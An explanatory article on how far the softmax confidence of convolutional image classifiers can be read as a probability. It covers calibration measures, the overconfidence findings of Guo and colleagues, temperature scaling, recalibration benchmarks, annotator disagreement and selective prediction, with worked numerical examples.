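# Softmax probabilities as confidence measures in convolutional networks, compared with Bayesian predictive uncertainty

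## What does a softmax probability claim, and when is it reliable?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which usually end in a softmax layer that turns the network's raw scores into one number per class. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, and people often read the largest one, the softmax confidence, as the chance that the network is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of decisions that depend on confidence. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network has low confidence about whether there is an obstruction, and an automated diagnosis should go to a human doctor when confidence is low. Bayesian methods measure confidence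 differently, by averaging over many possible networks rather than relying on one.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The first convolutional layer slides a set of filters across the image. Each filter is a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three. At every position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that part of the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative sums with zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. Filters in later layers therefore respond to combinations of edges, and eventually to things like fur or ears. Near the end, the network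 condenses its maps into a single list of features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those features for each class. That sum is the class's logit, an unnormalised score that can be any real number.

The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

Suppose a network produces logits of 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.2 for fox when given a photograph. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1.22, which add up to 24.03. Dividing each exponential by the total gives 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.05 for fox. The network therefore predicts cat with a softmax confidence of 0.84.

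Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division, but multiplying the logits does change them. Doubling the logits (to 6.0, 2.0 and 0.4) gives a confidence of 0.98, and halving them gives 0.62. The order of the classes stays the same, so the answer is "cat" every time and the right scale cannot be determined from accuracy.

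Any reason to interpret a softmax output such as 0.84 as a probability has to come from training. The arithmetic alone is not enough, because a network with random, untrained weights also produces three positive numbers that add up to 1.

### What cross-entropy rewards

During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the labelled images. The usual loss for an image is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class $y$. In the example above, the loss is 0.18 if the animal is a cat, 2.18 if it is a dog and 2.98 if it is a fox (using natural logarithms). The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

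This loss is lowest on average when the predicted probability matches the true frequency. Suppose a certain kind of blurred photograph shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, with nothing in the pixels to tell which. If the network outputs 0.99 for cat, its loss is very small on most of these photographs but very large on the rest, for an average of 1.39. The average loss is 0.76 for an output of 0.9 and 0.69 for 0.5. The minimum is 0.61, for an output of 0.7.

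The same holds for any number of classes. Write $q_k$ for the true probability of class $k$ given the image. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k q_k \log q_k \;+\; \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The network cannot change the part that contains only $q$. The rest, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. This makes the score strictly proper, meaning that the true distribution has a better expected score than any other forecast. The idea developed in weather forecasting, where people worried that a forecaster might get a better score by reporting something other than her real belief.

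Some sensible-looking scores are not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that a reward equal to the probability placed on the outcome is improper. With the blurred photographs, this reward would push the network to output 1.0 for cat. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because an output of 0.51 for cat scores the same as 0.7 or 0.99. Training for accuracy alone would therefore not favor any of these outputs over the others.

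The result also holds for conditional probabilities, which a classifier needs because it makes a different forecast for each image. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) proves that the expected value of a strictly proper score is lowest only when the forecast for each input matches the true distribution of outcomes given that input (leaving aside inputs that have probability zero). A classifier's expected cross-entropy is therefore lowest only when its softmax outputs are the true class probabilities.

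### The conditions behind the guarantee

This is a statement about an ideal minimum, and real training departs from it in several ways.

The theorem concerns expected loss, but training minimises the average loss over a finite set of pictures. A typical image dataset contains each picture once, with one label, so this average is lowest when the network gives every recorded label probability 1. A network can learn the 70–30 split in the blurred photographs only by pooling many similar pictures. If it is flexible enough to fit each picture separately, its training loss can approach zero without its probabilities getting any closer to the true ones.

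A model that is too inflexible can also be miscalibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) construct an example with one input variable and two equally common classes, the first spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so its probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. The same model could match them perfectly by outputting 0.5 everywhere, but training minimises cross-entropy, which is lower for the S-curve.

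Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, in the two-class setting, predicted probabilities match observed frequencies if and only if no remapping of the model's outputs could reduce the expected loss. This condition is easier to meet than finding the ideal minimum. For example, if the event happens on only 80% of the occasions when a model outputs 0.9, replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the loss. A deep network can carry out simple remappings with a few extra layers, so good training could plausibly find these improvements. But the condition concerns loss on fresh data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older image classifiers, which engineers trained to fit small datasets almost perfectly, met it only on the training set, which would fit with the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured in 2017.

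Finally, the expectation in the theorem is taken over the same kind of data that the network trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data in use. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the kinds of shift with an imagined classifier that sorts apes from bears. The classifier might receive corrupted images, or apes of a breed absent from its training set, and one of its classes would still be correct. It might also receive a meerkat or a photograph of a house number, for which neither class is correct. Inputs from a different source than the training data, often of no known class, are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The softmax still divides a total of 1 between "ape" and "bear" for the house number, although training with cross-entropy on apes and bears placed no penalty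 on any particular division for such an input.

### Three things "reliable" can mean

People who ask whether softmax confidence is reliable may want quite different things from it.

One is calibration: of the predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

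This version checks only the top class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also describes a stricter version that covers the probabilities of all classes. Among all images to which the network gives "fox" a probability of 0.3, about 30% should be foxes, even when "fox" is not the top class.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $n$ test predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ they take the fraction of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

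$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points in the average bin.

Calibration is a poor measure of how informative a model's predictions are. A forecaster who predicts the long-run average every day is calibrated but nearly useless, and *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes that a model can be calibrated even when its predictions are far from the true class probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim of forecasting as making predictions as sharp as possible (using high and low probabilities) while keeping them calibrated.

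Another demand is ranking. Someone who wants to send the doubtful 10% of images to a human needs the wrong answers to have lower confidence than the right ones, and the actual values do not matter. Researchers call this failure detection, and they usually measure it by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one right prediction and one wrong prediction at random, with confidences $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$. Then

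$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where the second part counts a tie as half a success. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Confidence should also drop on unfamiliar inputs. A low ECE and a high AUROC on an ordinary test set don't show that it does, because such a test set contains no unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often test for this with another AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks familiar images above OOD ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that this test can penalise appropriate confidence, such as when a classifier correctly labels an ape of an unseen breed. The objection doesn't apply to the house number, because every available label is wrong.

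### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank its correct predictions above its errors, or vice versa. For example, two classifiers might each get 800 of 1,000 test images right. Classifier A outputs a confidence of 0.80 on every image, while classifier B outputs 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
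|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence when right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.188 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All of A's predictions fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. B's predictions also fall into one bin, from 0.9 to 1.0. Their average confidence is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.988 and their accuracy is 0.80, so B's ECE is 0.188. However, B's AUROC is 1, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

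Binning slightly understates B's calibration error. B's 0.99 predictions are always right, a gap of 0.01, and its 0.98 predictions are always wrong, a gap of 0.98. The weighted average of those gaps is 0.204. With only ten bins, both groups fall into the same bin, where the small underconfidence in the first offsets part of the overconfidence in the second.

Which classifier is better depends on how its scores are used. If a user treats each score as the probability that the answer is right, A is accurate and B is dangerous, because every answer B scores at 0.98 is wrong. B is ideal if the user can reject images, since a threshold of 0.985 removes all 200 errors and keeps all 800 right answers, whereas any threshold on A keeps everything or nothing. B's fault is also much easier to repair. A user with some labelled held-out images could measure how often answers scored 0.99 and 0.98 are right,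 then replace those scores with the measured rates. Replacing A's scores in this way can't rank its answers, because they all have the same score of 0.80.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, make the same point with two imaginary stock-market models. One is right 95% of the time and always outputs 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but outputs 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong, so an investor who acted only on the 0.6 predictions would never lose. ECE and cross-entropy don't reflect the second model's advantage, but AUROC does. The paper adds that counterexamples in the other direction are easy to build, and concludes that the choice of measure should depend on the application.

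### Two sources of uncertainty

A network can have good reason to be unsure in two ways. One is aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the label that would remain even for someone who knew the true class probabilities. For example, a thumbnail may be so small that a cat and a small dog produce the same pixels. More thumbnails of this kind would not help, and if the two animals are equally common, the best possible output is 0.5 for each.

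Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose the training set for the ape-and-bear classifier contains brown and black bears but no polar bears. Some settings of the network's weights might rely on body shape and others on dark fur. Both could fit the training photographs equally well but give opposite answers for a polar bear. Adding labelled photographs of polar bears would reduce this uncertainty by ruling out the settings that rely on dark fur. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) counts OOD inputs as a source of epistemic uncertainty for this reason.

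Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the choice of model and inputs. A classifier that receives only thumbnails cannot identify the animal in the thumbnail, but one that receives a sharper photograph of the same animal might. De Jong and colleagues warn that current methods for classification cannot reliably measure the two kinds separately.

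A single trained network can represent the first kind of doubt by assigning the thumbnail probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. For the polar bear, its one setting of the weights produces perhaps 0.97 for "ape", and this output doesn't reflect the other settings that fit the training data equally well. A Bayesian network instead uses a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions of many settings from that distribution. If those predictions differ for the polar bear, the average moves away from 0 and 1, and their spread separately indicates that the training data did not determine the answer.

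## Do softmax probabilities match how often the network is right?

A conventionally trained convolutional network usually assigns its predictions higher probabilities than its accuracy justifies, although adjusting them with a single number fitted on held-out images can remove most of the gap. Some newer networks need much less correction, and some training methods tend to cause underconfidence instead.

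### The overconfidence measured in 2017

Guo and colleagues compared two convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in 100 classes. One was a five-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s. The other was a 110-layer ResNet, a much newer design with shortcuts around its layers that make such a deep network trainable. The ResNet was right 72% of the time and LeNet 55%. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but the ResNet's was much too high. The ResNet's ECE of 0.165 implies an average confidence of about 89% if it was overconfident in every bin.

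The paper reports similar measurements for other networks and datasets, including ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and SVHN (cropped pictures of house numbers):

| Network (layers) | Dataset | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (5) | CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 0.030 |
| ResNet (110) | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 0.046 |
| LeNet (5) | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 0.049 |
| DenseNet (40) | CIFAR-100 | 26.5% | 0.104 |
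| ResNet (110) | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 0.165 |
| ResNet (50) | Birds (200 species) | 22.5% | 0.092 |
| ResNet (152) | ImageNet | 22.3% | 0.055 |
| ResNet (152) | SVHN | 2.0% | 0.004 |

The ECE on SVHN is low partly because the network is almost always right, which leaves little room for overconfidence. Even if it gave every answer a confidence of 1, its ECE would only equal its error rate. Dividing ECE by the error rate accounts for this. The ratio is 0.22 for SVHN, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.59 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.11 for LeNet on CIFAR-100. By this measure the ResNet on CIFAR-10 is the worst calibrated in the table, although its ECE is below 0.05.

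Guo and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. They varied the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and the number of filters per layer in a 14-layer ResNet. ECE grew substantially with both, and even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to stabilise training, made a six-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the learning rate. As they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Engineers had been moving towards deeper networks with batch normalisation and little weight decay, so all of these trends favoured overconfidence, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that the trends caused it.

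### Why confidence rises when accuracy does not

Cross-entropy offers a plausible mechanism. Suppose a network already classifies every training image correctly. It can still reduce its training loss by making its logits larger. The table takes the logits 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2 for cat, dog and fox, and multiplies all three by the same factor:

| Factor | Confidence in "cat" | Loss if it is a cat | Loss if it is a dog |
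|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.00 |

On the training set, every image that produces these logits is a cat, so larger logits always reduce the loss. Some new images that produce the same logits will be dogs, and the loss on those grows as the logits do. Accuracy is the same in every row. A larger network can fit the whole training set more easily, after which further training mostly raises its confidence. Weight decay works against this because larger logits usually require larger weights.

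Guo and colleagues observed this pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and both the test error and the test cross-entropy fell at once. The cross-entropy then rose again while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Anyone using accuracy to decide when to stop would have kept training while the probabilities got worse.

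### What changed with newer networks

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested whether the trend had continued, using 180 image classifiers from 16 families. One convolutional family, BiT, consists of ResNets trained first on a large labelled dataset and then on ImageNet. Two other families, Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, do not use conventional convolutions. ViT splits an image into patches and relates them through attention, while MLP-Mixer processes patches with fully connected layers.

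All three families were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than older networks, before any correction. Convolution therefore does not by itself make a network badly calibrated. The families differed in calibration only after the researchers corrected each network's overall level of confidence. ViT was then better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy. Larger members of most families were more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated, which agrees with the 2017 results for ResNets.

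The researchers tested whether network size or the amount of pretraining data could explain the gap between families, and found that neither did. No size of BiT network matched ViT on both accuracy and calibration. More pretraining data barely changed calibration, with one BiT network having a corrected ECE of 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 after 12.8 million and 0.0185 after 300 million. Longer pretraining made BiT networks more accurate but worse calibrated, as expected from the mechanism above. The researchers conclude that architecture is probably a major factor. However, they reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and the families may differ in training details that the experiments did not vary.

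Calibration generally worsened as blur, pixelation and other damage to ImageNet photographs increased, which Ovadia and colleagues had also found in 2019, but it worsened more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images, but their calibration worsened less on damaged ones.

A small loss of calibration may be worth accepting for higher accuracy. The same study compared two BiT networks on a task where the user incurs a fixed penalty for ignoring a doubtful answer. One network had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

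Severe overconfidence has not disappeared. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, trained a convolutional network to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 and checked it on 10,000 test images. They fitted a curve that converts each score $x$ for "vehicle" into a calibrated probability:

$$g(x) = \frac{\delta x^{\gamma}}{\delta x^{\gamma} + (1-x)^{\gamma}}.$$

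Setting both parameters to 1 would leave the scores unchanged. The fitted values were $\delta = 0.89$ and $\gamma = 0.17$, which turn a score of 0.99 into a probability of about 0.66. The network was used to illustrate a monitoring method, so the result shows how large the error can be but doesn't establish what is typical.

Label smoothing, a common training technique, can make a network underconfident. It moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the target for the correct class is 0.91 instead of 1. A network that fitted this target perfectly would have a confidence of 0.91 on images it always gets right. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that training with smoothed labels is not a proper scoring rule, because the output that minimizes the loss generally differs from the true class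 probabilities. In practice, smoothing can offset the overconfidence that ordinary training produces, so the network may end up either overconfident or underconfident.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction works well. Temperature scaling leaves the trained weights alone and divides every logit by one positive constant, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

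$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. As $T$ grows, all classes approach the same probability.

Suppose a network produces logits of 6.0, 3.0 and 1.0 for cat, dog and fox. The ordinary softmax gives probabilities of 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ gives 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 20.09, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 26.22, so the new probabilities are 0.766, 0.171 and 0.063.

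To choose the temperature, an engineer runs the trained network on labelled images it has not trained on, stores the logits, and searches for the $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. Suppose there are 100 such images, all with the logits above, and 77 are cats, 17 are dogs and 6 are foxes. The average cross-entropy is 0.865 at $T = 1$, 0.698 at 1.5, 0.671 at 2 and 0.713 at 3. The best temperature is therefore close to 2, where the confidence of 0.77 matches the 77% of images that are cats.

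Guo and colleagues also show that, at the best temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit weighted by the softened probabilities. In the example, the true classes have an average logit of 0.77 × 6 + 0.17 × 3 + 0.06 × 1 = 5.19. The weighted average is 5.83 at $T = 1$, which is too high, and 5.17 at $T = 2$. A real held-out set contains many sets of logits, so this equality holds only on average across them, and the match may be poor for any particular kind of image.

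Rescaling the logits by a positive number doesn't change the predicted class or the accuracy, but it can change how images rank by confidence.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and that of the 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. Guo and colleagues found that finding the temperature takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

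More flexible corrections improved calibration little or made it worse in their tests. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, but the learned multipliers were nearly equal, so the result was nearly the same as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling lets every logit affect every class. On CIFAR-100 this requires fitting 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, and the ResNet's ECE rose to 0.255.

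The engineer needs to fit the temperature on held-out images. On training images that the network classifies perfectly, the loss would fall as $T$ approached zero, so fitting would push every confidence towards 1. The held-out images also need to resemble the images the network will classify in use, since a temperature fitted on clear photographs may not suit blurred ones.

Even with suitable data, a single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, so it cannot correct a network that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

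Changes to training can complement temperature scaling. Horowitz and Gal add a penalty when a network gives different predictions to examples that it represents similarly. They prove that averaging the confidences of two such neighbours can remove only the error that differs between them, which leaves any shared overconfidence for temperature scaling to address. After temperature scaling, their method had the lowest cross-entropy of the training methods they compared in seven of eight image and tabular settings. Before scaling, their method's weakest measure was ECE.

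### What ECE hides

Most of the figures above are ECE values, which depend on how researchers divide the predictions into bins. Wide bins understate the error. For example, the ECE of classifier B from the previous section rose from 0.188 to 0.204 once the bins separated its two scores.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault. Each contains few images, so its measured accuracy is noisy. If a perfectly calibrated network assigns a confidence of 0.80 to all 400 images in a bin, the measured accuracy will differ from 0.80 by about 0.016 on average, by chance alone. With 25 images, the average difference is about 0.064. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* used 100 bins of about 400 ImageNet images each, so small differences between its ECE values, many of which are around 0.02,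 are weak evidence of real differences in calibration.

The same paper shows that this bias depends on accuracy. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. In a bin of $n$ images, chance raises the squared gap between accuracy and confidence by an average of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, C]\right).$$

A more accurate network tends to have less variation in $A$ and a closer link between $A$ and $C$, which both reduce the bias. This difference in bias between networks can reverse a conclusion. Among BiT networks after temperature scaling, ECE was nearly linear in the error rate, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. Claims that accurate networks are worse calibrated therefore need a check with other bins or another measure. In this study, the comparison between families gave the same result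 under such checks.

The usual form of ECE also ignores every class except the top one. Suppose a network gives each scan in a group a probability of 0.6 for "benign", 0.4 for "infection" and 0 for "cancer", when 60% of the scans are benign and 40% show cancer. Its ECE is zero because its confidence in the top class matches its accuracy of 60%.

Averages can hide badly calibrated groups too. If a network has a confidence of 0.80 on every photograph but is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 65% of nighttime ones, an equal mix of the two again gives an ECE of zero. Horowitz and Gal therefore warn that a low ECE does not imply calibration at any particular input. The average can also hide a badly calibrated bin. The SVHN network in the first table had an ECE of 0.004, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 0.19 in its worst bin. That bin may have held very few images, and Guo and colleagues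 caution that the worst-bin measure is very sensitive to binning.

### Judging corrections by proper scores

These problems matter most when researchers choose between corrections, because a correction can reduce ECE by discarding information. The extreme case is replacing every prediction with the overall class frequencies.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, propose to measure the improvement in a proper score instead. Their main choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, added up over the classes. For a correction $g$ applied to a classifier $f$, the improvement is

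$$\Phi(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(g(f(x_i)), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the Brier score and the $n$ images come from a test set. A proper score reflects both calibration and how well the predictions separate different outcomes. A correction only has access to the classifier's outputs, so it cannot improve the separation. If the score gets better, the calibration must have improved by more than any loss of separation.

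Two corrections each bring classifier B's ECE to zero but improve its average squared error by different amounts. The first replaces all of B's scores with 0.80. The second replaces 0.99 with 1 and 0.98 with 0, since B's answers are always right at the higher score and always wrong at the lower one. Treating "the answer is right" as the event, B's average squared error is 0.192 before correction. The first correction lowers it by 0.032, to 0.160, and the second lowers it by 0.192, to 0.

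CalArena applies this measure to nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, most of them tabular. The vision part includes older convolutional networks such as LeNet and ResNet, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and vision transformers. Berta and colleagues summarise each correction by its winrate, the average share of other methods it outperforms, and they count the uncorrected predictions as one of the methods.

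In 20 multiclass vision experiments, including CIFAR-100, medical images and bird species, the uncorrected predictions had a winrate below 0.2, so recalibration was still worthwhile in a collection that includes modern networks. Structured matrix scaling did best, with a winrate near 0.95. It has as many parameters as the matrix scaling that failed in 2017, but it penalises large parameter values, with a penalty that depends on the number of classes and the number of held-out images. Structured vector scaling and ordinary vector scaling came next. Across all the multiclass benchmarks, matrix scaling without such penalties barely improved on a single temperature.

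Simpler corrections worked better on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, which made it too slow to include. Ensemble temperature scaling performed best in nearly every comparison across eight networks. It takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and an equal probability for every class. Structured vector scaling came second and plain temperature scaling third. Methods that correct each class separately and then rescale the results to add up to 1 mostly made the predictions worse.

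Binning, which replaces every score in a bin with that bin's measured frequency, ranked well on ECE but worsened the Brier score. This fits Guo and colleagues' earlier results, in which binning reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ImageNet network from 0.055 to 0.044. It also changed many of the network's predicted classes, and the error rate rose from 22% to 48%.

These rankings call for some caution because a winrate counts a tiny improvement as a full win, the ImageNet results rest on only eight networks, and CalArena and structured matrix scaling come from the same researchers. The benchmark compares corrections, not architectures, so we can't tell from its winrates whether ConvNeXt needs less correction than an older ResNet. The finding that smooth corrections do better than bins is better supported, because it also appears in tabular data.

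### When people disagree about the label

All of these measures treat the recorded label as correct. For ambiguous images, that label is often the majority vote of several people. If 70% of annotators call a blurred animal a cat and 30% call it a dog, the recorded label is "cat". A network trained on many such labels learns to output a probability near 1, and a calibration test that uses the same kind of label will rate that probability as well calibrated.

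Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measure calibration against the annotators' answers instead. They draw a label for each image from its distribution of answers, compute ECE, and average the result over 100 sets of draws. A confidence of 0.7 in "cat" is then right for the blurred animal, because a randomly chosen annotator would answer "cat" 70% of the time.

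An experiment with a small network and three clusters of artificial points demonstrates the problem. Two clusters have certain labels. In the middle one, the labels are split 70–30, and the majority vote always gives the same label. Measured against the majority votes, the network was underconfident, so temperature scaling with $T = 0.62$ raised its confidence. This lowered the ECE against the votes from 0.033 to 0.011. But the network was already overconfident relative to the true label distribution, and the ECE against that distribution rose from 0.063 to 0.096. Two other standard corrections ended up almost equally far from the true distribution.

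For a ResNet-50 tested on CIFAR-10 images that were each labelled by many people, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority-vote labels and 3.18 with the full distribution of answers. For the logits 6.0, 3.0 and 1.0, these temperatures would give confidences of 0.76 and 0.63. The network was overconfident by either standard, but the majority votes understated by how much. Tao and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that voted labels bias the temperature downwards in this way. On an ambiguous image, more confidence in the majority class always improves the fit to the vote, but it improves the fit to the full distribution only until it reaches the majority's share of the answers.

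The remedy is to fit the correction to the human answers. The best version reduced the ECE against annotators by 55 to 87% relative to ordinary temperature scaling, across two image-and-text benchmarks with real annotations and two skin-lesion benchmarks with simulated ones. One randomly chosen annotation per image worked as well as the full distribution for fitting a temperature, so the data need not cost more than ordinary labels. Another version, which needs only the votes and softens them according to the network's confidence, reduced the ECE by 9 to 77%.

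Whether softmax probabilities should match the annotators' labels depends on the task. Even if 30% of people see a dog in a tiny photograph of a cat, a user who wants to know which animal was photographed needs probabilities that match how often each animal is really there. Agreement with annotators is the better target when the category is a matter of judgement, or when expert opinion is the only reference, as it may be for a skin lesion that nobody has biopsied.

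## Does higher softmax confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

A network can be overconfident on nearly every image and still be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses AUROC to measure how well the largest softmax probability, without any correction, separates right answers from wrong ones on vision, language and speech tasks. The CIFAR results below come from a wide ResNet, which is convolutional, and the others come from networks without convolutions.

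| Task | Test error | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.80, so a user who read that number as a probability would expect four in five of them to be right. But a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 93% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a softmax probability is misleading on its own, but that the ordering of the probabilities is informative. They proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

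When errors are rare, an AUROC of 0.93 can overstate how useful confidence is for finding them. If a user flags every answer below some confidence threshold, the precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. On CIFAR-10, the average precision across thresholds was 43%, compared with 5% for flagging at random, so on average more than half of the flagged answers were right. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was lower but the average precision was higher, at 62%, because a fifth of all answers were wrong.

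### Answering only the confident cases

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. C. K. Chow studied this option for character recognition in 1957. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence ranks the answers well, tends to lower risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. In an example from Galil and colleagues, a ResNet-18 is right on about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. On the 80% of images where it is most confident, it is right about 99.5% of the time.

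The following table lists ten predictions from most to least confident, of which seven are right and three are wrong. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the classifier answers only that image and those above it. The last column gives the risk under a perfect ranking, which would put the three errors at the bottom.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk under perfect ranking |
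|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.91 | right | 40% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.86 | right | 50% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.72 | wrong | 70% | 0.286 | 0 |
| 0.65 | right | 80% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. If $r_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident of $n$ predictions, then

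$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k.$$

Here it is 0.201. The wrong answer with 0.95 confidence accounts for 71% of that total, because the classifier accepts it at every coverage from 30% up.

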